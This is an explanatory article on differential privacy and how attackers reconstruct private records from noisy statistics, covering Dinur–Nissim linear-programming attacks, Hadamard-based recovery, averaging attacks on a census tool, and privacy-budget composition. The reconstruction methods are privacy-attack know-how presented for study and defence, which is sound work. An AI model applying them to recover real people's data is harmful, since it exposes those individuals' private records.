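# Differential Privacy and the Recovery of Training Data: What an Attacker Can Reconstruct Exactly, Approximately or Not at All

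## What differential privacy promises

A randomised computation on personal data satisfies differential privacy (DP) if the probabilities of its possible outputs stay nearly the same when one person's record is changed, added or removed. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016) is the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced the idea. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have since adopted DP. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is guidance from NIST, the US federal standards agency, on judging claims about DP. NIST gives the example of a software vendor that guarantees nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database.

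Suppose a hospital keeps a table in which each row lists one patient's age, postcode, test results and diagnosis. It publishes counts from the table with random noise added, or it trains a model on the table and releases the model. An attacker who has only the published output might be able to recover the rows exactly, recover them approximately, or do no better than a stranger could by guessing. The definition of differential privacy (DP) concerns how hard it is to tell two datasets apart, so it takes further reasoning to determine what the attacker can recover.

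The noise is needed because exact counts can reveal information about individuals. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes an attack that uses two counts from a medical database, the number of people who have the sickle cell trait and the number of people not named X who have it. Both counts cover large groups, but subtracting the second from the first reveals whether Mr X has the trait.

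### The inequality

A mechanism M is a randomised computation that takes the private dataset and releases an output, which may be a number, a table or the weights of a neural network. Two datasets S and S′ are adjacent if they differ in one unit of data, usually one record that somebody adds, removes or replaces. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

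Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

E stands for anything an observer might look for in the output, such as "the published count is above 400" or "the model completes this sentence with that patient's name". The left side is the probability of E when the data are S, and the right side starts from the probability of E when the data are S′. Since S and S′ can swap places, the bound works in both directions. The datasets are fixed, so all the probability comes from the mechanism's own randomness. The inequality has to hold for every adjacent pair, including the worst.

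The number ε sets the factor by which one record can change a probability. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, at ε = 1 it is about 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, enough to raise a one-in-a-million chance to about 2%. A privacy budget is the total privacy loss a data holder will allow over all releases about the same data. A larger budget means weaker protection.

The δ allows the bound on the ratio to fail with a small probability. When δ = 0, the guarantee is "pure" ε-DP. It is easy to underestimate how small δ needs to be. Suppose a mechanism publishes each patient's unaltered row with probability δ and otherwise omits it. This satisfies the inequality with ε = 0, yet with 10,000 patients and δ = 1/10,000 it releases one complete row on average. Dwork and colleagues use a mechanism of this kind to explain why their definition compares probabilities by ratio and not by difference,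 and they object to the "lottery" in which a few unlucky people have their data fully exposed. The usual remedy is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records. At δ = 10⁻⁹, the same mechanism would release a row about once in 100,000 runs.

### Noise on a bit and noise on a count

The oldest mechanism that satisfies the definition is randomised response, which social scientists have used since the 1960s to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each patient has a secret bit, say 1 for diabetic and 0 for not. The mechanism reports each bit truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. Changing one patient's bit affects only that patient's report, and it changes the probability of each possible report by a factor of e^ε, so the mechanism is ε-DP.

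At ε = 0.1 a report is true 52.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. At ε = 1 it is true 73% of the time, and at ε = 3 about 95%. An attacker who believes every report at ε = 3 therefore gets about 95% of the diabetes column right, even though the mechanism satisfies pure DP. The chance of getting all 10,000 entries right is about one in 10²¹¹.

If the hospital only wants to publish how many patients are diabetic, it can get a much more accurate count by adding noise once, to the total. The amount of noise depends on the question's sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that the true answer can differ between two adjacent datasets. For a count, Δ = 1, since one patient adds at most one. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number y whose density is proportional to exp(−ε|y|/Δ), which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Shifting this density by Δ changes its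 value at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies the inequality. At ε = 1 the error has a standard deviation of 1.4 patients, however large the hospital. An estimate of the same count from randomised response over 10,000 patients would be off by about 96.

Mr X is now reasonably safe. If each of the two sickle cell counts carries Laplace noise at ε = 1, their difference has an error with standard deviation 2, and the attacker is trying to see whether the true difference is 0 or 1. (The two releases together cost ε = 2, because losses on the same data add up.)

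The other common choice is Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation σ that also scales with Δ. Gaussian tails fall off so fast that the ratio between two shifted curves grows without limit far from the centre. No finite ε covers every output, so the Gaussian mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP only with δ above zero.

### Post-processing and groups

Anything computed from a DP output, without going back to the data, is also DP with the same ε and δ. This post-processing property holds because any event in the final result corresponds to an event in the mechanism's output, and the DP inequality already covers every event in that output.

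An attack on the hospital's noisy counts is post-processing, so any program's guess at Alice's row is itself the output of a DP mechanism. The probability that the program prints Alice's true row is therefore at most e^ε times the probability that it would have printed the same row had Alice never been a patient, plus δ. This bound holds for every program and every outside dataset, so neither a faster computer nor a voter register lets the attacker exceed it. However, the bound only limits how much Alice's data can raise the probability, so it does not prevent a correct guess that was already likely without her data.

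The guarantee also weakens for groups. If two datasets differ in k records, changing one into the other takes k single-record steps, each of which changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so an ε-DP mechanism is kε-DP for groups of size k. With ε = 0.1, a family of four gets ε = 0.4, which is still strong, but a ward of 200 patients gets ε = 20, which guarantees almost nothing. When δ is above zero, it grows too, and Bun and Steinke (2016) note in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* that the group guarantee becomes meaningless at a size on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 14 people.

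Group privacy is also why ε can't be set almost to zero for safety. If ε is far smaller than one over the number of records, even two datasets with no record in common produce nearly the same output, so the output is useless. Any mechanism that reveals something about the population must also reveal a little about each person in it.

### Two other ways to state the budget

The pair (ε, δ) is awkward for Gaussian noise, and much of the literature on recovery uses other measures. Bun and Steinke define ρ-zero-concentrated differential privacy, or ρ-zCDP, which constrains the privacy loss. This loss is the logarithm of the ratio Pr[M(S) = y]/Pr[M(S′) = y] at the observed output y. A large positive loss means that y is much more likely under S than under S′. The definition requires the Rényi divergence of order α between M(S) and M(S′), a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, to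 be at most ρα for every α > 1. In effect, the privacy loss must behave no worse than a Gaussian variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ.

Gaussian noise on a question of sensitivity Δ gives exactly ρ = Δ²/2σ². The ρ of successive releases simply add, and a group of k gets k²ρ. To return to the older terms, a ρ-zCDP mechanism is (ε, δ)-DP for every δ > 0 with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

A count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10 has ρ = 0.005, which converts to ε ≈ 0.53 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

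Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, keep the whole picture and do not squeeze it into one or two numbers. They imagine an attacker who sees the output and has to decide whether the data were S or S′. Such a test can go wrong in two ways: it can reject S when S is true (a false alarm, with probability α) or accept S when S′ is true (a miss). A mechanism is f-DP if no test with false alarm rate α can have a miss rate below f(α), for any adjacent pair. Ordinary (ε, δ)-DP is the special case

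f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε α, e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α)}.

For Gaussian noise, the curve depends only on μ = Δ/σ. At μ = 0.5, an attacker who balances the two error rates has a rate of 40% for each. At μ = 3, both rates drop to 7%, which Dong and colleagues call "basically non-private".

### Training a model

The standard method for neural networks is DP-SGD, a private form of stochastic gradient descent that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues developed in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Ordinary training repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient for each (the change in the model's parameters that would most quickly increase its error on that example), averages the gradients, and moves the parameters the opposite way. DP-SGD first shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C, so that no single example can push the sum of the gradients by more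 than C. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. An accounting procedure adds up the privacy loss over all steps. With batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues get ε ≈ 1.26 after 10,000 steps. The guarantee holds against an attacker who has the finished parameters, knows exactly how the training went and controls all the other training examples. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that the noise often makes the model significantly less accurate and that results depend heavily on the choice of C, σ, the learning rate and the batch size.

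### What the definition leaves out

The inequality does not refer to data recovery. It includes no attacker who tries to reconstruct a row and no score for how well the attempt went. It also includes no measure of distance between records, so replacing a patient aged 41 counts as one change whether the new patient is 42 and otherwise identical or has nothing in common with the first. Nor does it include any assumption about what the attacker knew beforehand.

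DP assumes nothing about what the attacker already knows. This is mostly a strength, because the guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, but it also limits what the guarantee covers. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom the attacker knows to be a smoker. A DP study shows that smoking is associated with lung disease in the population, and the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. The conclusion may be correct and unwelcome, but DP does not count it as a loss of Alice's privacy, because the attacker would have reached it even if she had not taken part in the study.

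Because the definition leaves all this out, nobody can read the chance of a successful attack directly from ε and δ. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a main difficulty in using DP. To turn these parameters into a risk, one has to specify the attacker's goal. In membership inference, the attacker holds a known record and decides whether it was in the dataset. In attribute inference, the attacker tries to learn one unknown field of a person's record, such as the diagnosis. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to produce the record itself or the whole dataset.

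An analysis of reconstruction must also specify what the attacker already knows. According to *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), recent work mostly assumes an informed attacker, who knows every record but one and wants to reconstruct that one. The baseline is this attacker's chance of success from prior knowledge alone, and the attacker's advantage is how much the mechanism's output raises the success rate above that baseline.

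Then there is the matter of what counts as success. Exact recovery is clear enough: the attacker outputs the true value with no error. Anything less goes by the name of "approximate" recovery, and Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, doubt that a single definition can cover all the cases. At least three different things share the word:

- Most records right. The attacker outputs the whole diabetes column, and 95% of the entries are correct. Each entry is simply true or false, and the attacker may not know which ones are false.
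- Each record nearly right. The attacker puts a patient's age within two years and blood pressure within five points, or produces a blurred but recognisable version of a scan. No value need be exact, and what counts as near depends on the kind of data.
- A plausible guess from the population. The attacker outputs a 70-year-old smoker with high blood pressure, and the hospital has a patient very like that. The guess may owe nothing to that patient's record.

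(Some authors also call (ε, δ)-DP "approximate differential privacy". That refers to the δ and has nothing to do with any of these.)

The population guess causes the most trouble because it can be mistaken for either of the others. Cohen and colleagues imagine that every large collection of images contains the Mona Lisa. An attacker could then produce a perfect match to a training image without learning anything from the model. Similarly, if 1% of the patients in a medical table have a certain disease, an attacker who writes "no" in every row gets 99% of the column right without looking at anything the hospital published, but misses every patient who has the disease.

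## Rebuilding a dataset from approximate answers

In 2003, three years before DP was defined, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied how much noise a data holder must add to published counts to stop an attacker from working out the data. Their paper, *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, showed that modest errors give little protection if the attacker gets enough answers. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) traces the concept of DP from these attacks through a series of later papers.

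### One secret bit per patient

Suppose a hospital has n patients and the attacker already knows everything about them except one bit each, say whether they are diabetic. Write the secret bits as a column s. A counting query asks how many patients in some group are diabetic. The group is a row of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each member, and the true answer is that row multiplied by s. Stacking k such rows gives a matrix Q, and the true answers are Qs. The hospital publishes

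a = Qs + e,

where every error in e is at most E in size. The literature usually writes E as αn, so that α is the error as a share of the whole dataset.

Without noise, rebuilding the dataset takes only ordinary algebra. If one of patients 1 and 2 has diabetes, one of patients 2 and 3 has it, and both patients 1 and 3 have it, then patient 2 does not, although no query was about a single person.

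*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the queries treat everybody alike and pick people out only by their data, so the attacker doesn't need to list patients by name. Any rule about the public columns, however odd, defines a group, such as "patients whose postcode and birth date have digits that add up to an even number". Fourteen yes-or-no attributes are enough to give 10,000 patients different descriptions. Banning queries about small groups wouldn't help much, because a random group contains about half the patients.

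### Asking about every group

In Dinur and Nissim's exhaustive attack, the attacker asks about all 2^n possible groups, then looks for any column of n bits that fits every published answer to within E. At least one such column exists, since the true column fits. The claim is that every column that fits is wrong on at most 4E bits, or 4αn.

To see why, let A be the set of diabetic patients whom the candidate marks as healthy. One of the queries counts the diabetic patients in exactly this group. The true count is |A|, and the candidate's count is 0. The published answer lies within E of both, so |A| is at most 2E. The same argument applies to the set B of healthy patients whom the candidate marks as diabetic, so the candidate is wrong about at most 4E patients in total. The attacker never learns which patients are in A or B, but the bound still holds because the 2^n queries include one for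 each group.

With 1,000 patients, the attacker gets at least 800 bits right even if the published counts are off by up to 50. If half the patients are diabetic, a group of 500 contains about 250 diabetics, so an error of 50 would change that count by about 20%.

Recovery becomes exact once E is below 1/4, because 4E is then less than 1 and the number of wrong bits must be a whole number. The proof actually gives a little more. A and B each have at most 2E members, so both are empty whenever E is below 1/2. (At that point the attacker could also just round every answer to the nearest whole number.)

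At E = 1/2, exact recovery fails. For every group that includes Alice, the hospital can publish the number halfway between the count if she is diabetic and the count if she isn't, and then no attacker can determine her bit. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that the Dinur–Nissim theory does not mean that every database can be uniquely reconstructed, but the attacker here still gets all but two bits right.

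More queries can't remove the remaining uncertainty. Suppose two datasets cover the same 1,000 patients, with 100 patients diabetic only in the first and another 100 only in the second. For any group, the two true counts differ by at most 100, so the hospital can publish the midpoint and stay within 50 of both. Both datasets are then consistent with the answers to all 2^1000 queries, and any guess is wrong on at least 100 bits for one of them. *Reconstruction and Secrecy under Approximate Distance Queries* (Moran and Nesterova, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. The attacker asks for distances to a hidden point, and each answer may be off by up to δ. Even with unlimited queries, the best error the attacker can guarantee lies between δ and 2δ in a wide class of spaces. Counting queries are equivalent to a special case, up to constant factors in the noise.

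Whether 800 correct bits out of 1,000 is a success depends on the baseline. If only 100 patients are diabetic, guessing "no" for everybody gets 900 bits right. This guess can even pass the attacker's test, because all 100 of its errors are in A.

The argument also works for numeric secrets, where an approximate reconstruction gets each record nearly right. If the attacker asks for sums of ages and each sum is off by at most 50 years, the errors in the 1,000 reconstructed ages add up to at most 200 years.

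### About n random groups

Nobody can ask 2^1000 questions, a number with 302 digits. Dinur and Nissim's efficient attack needs far fewer queries but more accurate answers. In the version that *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* presents, the attacker

1. picks a number of random groups proportional to n, flipping a coin for each patient in each group;
2. collects the noisy counts;
3. finds n numbers between 0 and 1 that fit every count to within αn;
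4. rounds each number to 0 or 1.

Step 3 is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Requiring 0s and 1s at that step could mean searching all 2^n candidates. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) applies the method to Diffix, a commercial query system, and reports perfect recovery of the targeted data.

Random groups are useful because a bad candidate rarely fits the answers for all of them. Suppose a candidate is wrong on m bits. Each wrong bit in a group raises or lowers the candidate's count for that group by one. These errors partly cancel, as in a random walk, but they typically leave the count off by at least about √m/2. If a candidate fits the published answers, its counts differ from the true ones by at most 2αn, so m is at most of order α²n².

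*What is Aggregate?* (2021), a draft textbook chapter, works this out for 20n queries. Each query has at least a one-in-ten chance of ruling out any given candidate that is wrong on 256α²n² bits or more. The chance that none of the 20n queries rules it out is at most 0.9^(20n), which is less than 2^(−2n). There are only 2^n candidates, so the chance that any such candidate remains is below 2^(−n). This proof covers a search over columns of 0s and 1s; the chapter's bound for the linear program has an extra factor of log(1/α).

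The number of wrong bits grows with E², so it is a small share of n only if E is well below √n. √n is 100 for 10,000 patients and about 32 for the earlier 1,000. Errors of 50 are therefore too large for this attack's guarantee in the smaller dataset, although the exhaustive attack still gets 800 bits right. Using more queries than this attack but fewer than the exhaustive one raises the tolerable error slowly. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) reports that an attacker with k random queries and unlimited computing time can tolerate errors up to a constant times √(n log(k/n)).

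The √n threshold matters because the sampling error in a count is also of order √n if the hospital's patients are a random sample from some population. A researcher would readily ignore noise much smaller than that, but the attack works when the noise is that small.

### The same attack with fixed groups

*New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (Dwork and Yekhanin, 2008) replaces the random groups with n fixed ones and the linear program with a Fourier transform. This attack takes about n log n steps, compared with a worst case of about n⁵ log⁴ n for the original attack. Its proof is also short, and Dwork, Smith and colleagues give a slightly different version of it.

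Let n be a power of two, and let H be a Hadamard matrix, an n × n table of +1s and −1s for which H times itself is n times the identity matrix. Each row splits the patients into a plus group and a minus group. The attacker asks for the number of diabetics in each and subtracts, which gives Hs plus an error of at most 2E per row. Multiplying these n differences by H/n gives

s + He/n,

the true bits plus an error for each patient. This multiplication divides the sum of the squared errors by n. The sum was at most n · 4E² before, so it is now at most 4E². Rounding produces a wrong bit only where the error is at least 1/2, which uses up 1/4 of that total. So at most 16E² bits are wrong.

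If each answer is off by at most 10, the attacker gets at most 1,600 bits wrong, whether the hospital has 10,000 patients or 10 million.

This is still a worst case, in which the hospital may choose its errors to do the most damage. Independent random noise is easier to beat, because it averages out. Suppose there are 10,000 patients, half of them diabetic, and the attacker adds imaginary healthy patients to reach 16,384, the next power of two. The attack uses up to 32,768 counts. If each carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the estimate for each patient is off by a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ√2/128, and the expected results are:

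| Noise on each count (σ) | Wrong bits out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | about 120 |
| 50 | about 1,800 |
| 100 | about 3,300 |
| 500 | about 4,600 |

At σ = 10 the attacker will probably recover the whole column exactly, even though every single count was noisy. At σ = 500 the result is hardly better than flipping coins. (A hospital with a fixed privacy budget couldn't add so little noise to so many counts, because the losses add up.)

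### Blatant non-privacy

Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, call a mechanism blatantly non-private if an attacker can use its answers to produce a column that is wrong on only o(n) bits, a share that shrinks to zero as n grows. Dwork and Yekhanin's formal version requires this to happen with very high probability for every possible dataset. The survey by Dwork, Smith and colleagues uses a fixed limit of n/10 wrong bits.

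An attack that works on "every possible dataset" can't rely on guesses from the population. An attacker who relies on diabetes being rare, or more common with age, will fail on a dataset where the bits don't follow that pattern. An attack that works for all 2^n columns must therefore get its information from the answers.

A mechanism with a small privacy budget can't be blatantly non-private. The attacker's guess at one person's secret bit is post-processing of the mechanism's output, so flipping the true bit barely changes the probabilities of the guess. If coin flips determine the secret bits, each guess is right at most 57% of the time under (0.1, 0.1)-DP. *Reconstruction Attacks*, a set of lecture slides (Ullman, 2017), derives a limit on accuracy from this bound. If an attack recovers nine-tenths of the bits whenever all answers are accurate to within some α, then no (0.1, 0.1)-DP mechanism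 can be that accurate with probability 9/10 on every dataset.

### Wildly wrong answers

Dwork, McSherry and Talwar show that the attack still works when a hospital gives some nonsense answers, as long as they make up less than about 23.9% of the total and the rest are accurate. Their queries give each patient a random weight from a normal distribution, and their linear program minimises the sum of the absolute discrepancies with the published answers. The attacker recovers the column exactly if the other answers are exact, but may get a few bits wrong if they have small errors.

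A wrong candidate can fit better than the true data only if the corrupted queries account for at least half of the total gap between the two sets of answers. With normally distributed weights, the largest 23.9% of the gaps make up half of the total, so corrupting a smaller share of the queries isn't enough. If the hospital can corrupt a larger share, it can always make the linear program fail.

A slower attack works as long as slightly more than half the answers are accurate. Dwork and Yekhanin point out that if exactly half are accurate, the attacker may learn nothing. For example, if the hospital answers half the queries from the real column and the other half from a copy with every 0 and 1 swapped, the attacker can't tell whether all the patients have diabetes or none do.

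Dwork and Yekhanin also give an attack on one chosen patient, for which the number of queries doesn't depend on n. If 60% of the answers are accurate, about 2,000 weighted queries reveal the patient's bit with probability 3/4, and repeating the attack raises that probability. But the accurate answers must have very small errors, at most about 13 in this example, where a single patient's weight can be as high as 2,002.

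These attacks don't require a system that answers live queries. Statisticians often ask for a "noisy table" from which they can compute whatever they later need. If the answers computed from such a table are accurate for every query in an attack, the attacker can use the table instead.

### Ordinary statistics

An attacker can also use the tables that statistical agencies publish, instead of asking a hospital unusual questions about random groups. A marginal table counts the people with each combination of a few attributes, such as smokers over 60 who are diabetic. In *The Price of Privately Releasing Contingency Tables*, Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2010) study the release of all tables of k attributes, where k is a constant. They show that an attacker who knows the public attributes can recover almost all the secret bits if the noise is well below √n and n is much smaller than d^(k−1),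 where d is the number of public attributes. For tables that combine diabetes with two other attributes, d² must be much larger than n. With 300 yes-or-no attributes there are 44,850 pairs, several times the number of patients in a hospital of 10,000. The proof assumes that the public attributes are random, but real attributes such as age and blood pressure are correlated.

Dwork, Smith and colleagues note that publishing the coefficients of a logistic regression that predicts the secret bit from the public columns also gives the attacker linear equations in the secret bits. At the fitted coefficients, the predicted probabilities and the true bits have the same sum when weighted by any public column's values. An attacker who knows the public columns can compute this sum from the predicted probabilities, which gives the weighted sum of the true bits.

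Other families of queries are much safer. Suppose the hospital publishes, for every age, the number of diabetics younger than that age. If no two patients have the same age, subtracting consecutive exact counts reveals every patient's bit. But when the patients are sorted by age, a column that reads 1, 0, 1, 0, … and one that reads 0, 1, 0, 1, … disagree about every patient, while their threshold counts never differ by more than 1. Errors of 1/2 are therefore enough to make the two columns indistinguishable.

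Whether the exhaustive attack succeeds depends on the query matrix's partial discrepancy. For each pair of datasets that differ on a large share of the bits, take the biggest gap between their answers to the same query. The partial discrepancy is the smallest of these gaps over all such pairs. If it is more than twice the allowed error, no badly wrong candidate fits the answers, and the attack succeeds. Below that level, two very different datasets can fit the same answers. Random groups have a partial discrepancy of order √n, while for thresholds it is at most 1. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, a DP mechanism can answer threshold queries and histograms, which count people in separate bins, with noise far below √n.

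### Answering from half the data

Suppose the hospital flips a coin for each patient, permanently discards the records of those who get tails, and answers every query by counting the diabetics in the remaining half and doubling the count. For a group with 2,500 diabetics, the error has a standard deviation of 50, or 2%. Over k queries, the largest error is of order √(n log k).

No attacker can rebuild most of this dataset, however many queries the hospital answers. The discarded records have no influence on the answers, so the attacker can only guess at them. If the secret bits are evenly mixed, the attacker can expect to get at most 75% of them right, made up of all of the retained half and half of the rest. This also shows that the attacks are close to the best possible. No attack with about n queries can tolerate noise much above √n, and an attack that tolerates errors of 1% of n needs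 exponentially many queries.

But the retained patients have no protection. Each diabetic among them adds exactly 2 to every count that includes them, and there is no other noise, so an attacker with enough queries can identify all of these diabetics. The resulting list contains about half of the hospital's diabetics and no one else. In the exhaustive attack, up to 200 of the 1,000 bits were wrong, and the attacker couldn't tell which.

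Under the DP definition, this mechanism has ε = 0 and δ = 1/2, so it is another lottery, with far worse odds than the one that published a row in 10,000. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* uses the example to show that "preventing reconstruction attacks does not mean preserving privacy". Noise well above √n doesn't guarantee privacy either, because membership inference can still succeed against some answers with that much noise.

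## How repeated queries spend the privacy budget

The attacks on noisy counts assume that the error in each answer stays the same however many questions the attacker asks. Whether that is realistic depends on how the hospital handles queries. If it answers every query from the private records with fresh noise and sets no limit, a million queries can reveal the whole dataset. If it answers from the private records under a fixed total budget, allowing more queries means adding more noise to each answer. It can also spend the whole budget once, on a noisy table or a trained model, and let anyone query that. Those queries reveal nothing beyond what the table or model already contains, however many there are.

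### Fresh noise without a limit

Suppose the hospital adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the number of diabetics in a group, and draws new noise for each query. One answer is very private, with ε ≈ 0.05 at δ = 10⁻⁶. But if an attacker repeats the query m times and averages the answers, the error shrinks to 100/√m. It is 10 after 100 repeats, 1 after 10,000 and 0.1 after a million, at which point rounding the average almost always gives the exact count. The attacker can do this for a group with Alice and for the same group without her, then subtract the averages to learn whether she has diabetes.

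The obvious defence is to give the same noisy answer whenever a query is repeated. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) examines a version of this defence in TableBuilder, an online tool for Australian census tables. The tool's algorithm keeps the noise within a fixed range, replaces small counts with zero, and reuses noise whenever two queries match the same set of people.

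The attacker can get around this by asking for the same number in different ways. For example, a suburb's population equals its residents under 40 plus those aged 40 or over, and also its residents under 50 plus those aged 50 or over. These groups contain different people, so each gets its own noise. With 20 age bands, there are 524,287 ways to split the suburb in two. Asghar and Kaafar tested their attack on synthetic data, with noise of at most 2 in either direction. Using 400 queries per value, they recovered the whole histogram of a column with more than 107 values, including the small counts that the algorithm had replaced with zero. They conclude that the soundest remedy is to increase the noise with the number of queries.

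### Adding up the loss

Composition theorems determine how fast the noise has to grow. The simplest is basic composition: if k mechanisms use independent noise and satisfy DP with ε₁, …, ε_k, then all their outputs together satisfy DP with

ε = ε₁ + … + ε_k.

The probability of a series of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. Changing one record changes each separate probability by a factor of at most e^(ε_j), so the εs add up. This rule also holds when the attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) gives the version for (ε, δ)-DP, in which the δs add up as well.

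To keep the total privacy loss at ε, the hospital can allocate ε/k to each of the k counts, which requires Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2·k/ε on each count. For 100,000 counts and a total of ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 141,000, more than 100 times the largest possible count in a hospital with 1,000 patients.

But *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that the rule can't be improved for pure DP. Suppose Alice belongs to every group and every noisy answer is above the true count. Those answers are then exactly e^ε times as likely with her data as without it. However, this requires all k noise values to be positive, and the probability of that is about one in 10³⁰ for 100 queries.

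Advanced composition sets such rare outputs aside in exchange for a small δ. If each mechanism is ε₀-DP, its privacy loss lies between −ε₀ and ε₀, but the average loss is at most ε₀²/2, because positive and negative losses largely cancel. Over k queries the averages add up to at most kε₀²/2, while the random fluctuations around them grow only as √k. The total is

ε = kε₀²/2 + ε₀√(2k ln(1/δ)).

For queries that each have ε₀ = 0.1, with δ = 10⁻⁶, the two theorems give:

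| Number of queries | Total ε, basic | Total ε, advanced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 21.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 102.6 |

Basic composition gives the smaller bound on total privacy loss for up to about 30 queries. Advanced composition gives a much smaller bound for long series, and under a fixed total budget it lets the noise per query grow as √k instead of k, where k is the number of queries.

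Under ρ-zCDP, the values of ρ add, so k counts with Gaussian noise give a total of ρ = k/(2σ²). Bun and Steinke point out that even in this basic case, advanced composition overstates the total ε by a factor of order √ln(1/δ). With σ = 100, the averaging attack reaches ρ = 0.5 (ε ≈ 5.8) after 10,000 repeats and ρ = 50 (ε ≈ 103) after a million.

These totals all assume that one patient could affect every answer. If the hospital publishes the number of diabetics at each age, adding or removing one patient changes at most one count, so the whole histogram uses no more budget than a single count. Steinke notes that the noise here can scale with the total change across all the answers rather than with the number of answers.

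### A fixed total budget

If the hospital fixes a total budget ρ and wants to answer k counting queries, each answer needs Gaussian noise with

σ = √(k/(2ρ)).

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, about half of them diabetic, and an attacker knows everything about them except which ones are diabetic. The attacker asks how many diabetics are in each of 100,000 random groups of patients. With a total privacy budget of ρ = 0.5 for all the queries, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 316, about a third of the number of patients.

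Since the noise is Gaussian, the attacker can use least squares in place of the linear program. This means finding the 1,000 numbers whose counts come closest to the published ones, measured by the sum of the squared differences, and rounding each number to 0 or 1. To see how accurate this is, consider Alice. She is in about half of the groups. The average answer for groups that include her, minus the average for groups that don't, gives her bit once the attacker has corrected for everyone else. Each average covers about k/2 answers, so the noise in the difference has a variance of about 4σ²/k. Putting in the value of σ gives a standard deviation of

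2σ/√k = √(2/ρ).

The number of queries has dropped out. If the attacker asks twice as many questions, the variance of the noise in each answer doubles, and this exactly offsets the benefit of having twice as many answers to average. (The formula assumes that k is many times larger than n. With fewer queries the attacker does worse.)

For the 100,000 queries, the expected results are:

| Total budget ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Noise on each count (σ) | Error in each estimated bit | Bits right out of 1,000 |
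|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 1,000 | 6.3 | 532 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 316 | 2 | 599 |
| 5 | 21.6 | 100 | 0.63 | 785 |
| 50 | 103 | 32 | 0.2 | 994 |
| 100 | 174 | 22 | 0.14 | 999.8 |

Random guessing would get about 500 of the 1,000 bits right. At ρ = 0.5, the attacker gets about 60% right. Even an attacker who already knew the other 999 bits would have only a 64% chance of getting the last one right from the same answers. At ρ = 50, the attacker gets about 99% right, which is approximate recovery in the sense of "most records right". Exact recovery of the whole column requires a larger budget, since its chance is only about 0.2% at ρ = 50 but about 82% at ρ = 100.

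The linear-programming attack needs a number of queries proportional to n, with errors well below √n. A hospital that answers n queries under a total budget of ρ has to add noise of √(n/(2ρ)) to each answer, which equals √n when ρ = 0.5. With a smaller budget or more queries, the noise exceeds √n. To reduce the noise to a tenth of √n for n queries, the hospital would need a budget of ρ = 50.

In the table, though, the attacker still gets 99% of the bits right at ρ = 50, where the noise is about 32, or √1,000. The threshold applies to worst-case errors, but this noise is independent, and the attacker has 100 answers per patient to average it out.

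The same accounting applies to the Hadamard attack on 10,000 patients. At σ = 10, where exact recovery was likely, the attack's 32,768 counts use ρ ≈ 164, or ε ≈ 259. Raising σ to 500, where the attacker barely did better than flipping a coin, reduces this to ρ ≈ 0.066, or ε ≈ 2.

### Repeated and varied queries

Under a fixed budget, it matters whether a new query requests information that earlier queries did not. In *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates*, Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2026) study how accurately an attacker can estimate a numeric value from many noisy averages.

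Suppose one query gives the average blood pressure of 50 patients, and another gives the average for the same 50 plus Alice. The attacker multiplies the second answer by 51, subtracts 50 times the first, and gets Alice's blood pressure plus noise. Repeating either query measures the same difference again, which can make the estimate more precise. But in Zhang and colleagues' terms, it adds no new direction, so the attacker can't separate any values that they couldn't separate before.

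Let Δ be the most that one patient's value can change, and let the hospital make L releases, half of each kind. If the variance of the noise on each release is κ times its squared sensitivity, the best unbiased estimate of Alice's value has an error variance of

4Δ²κ/L.

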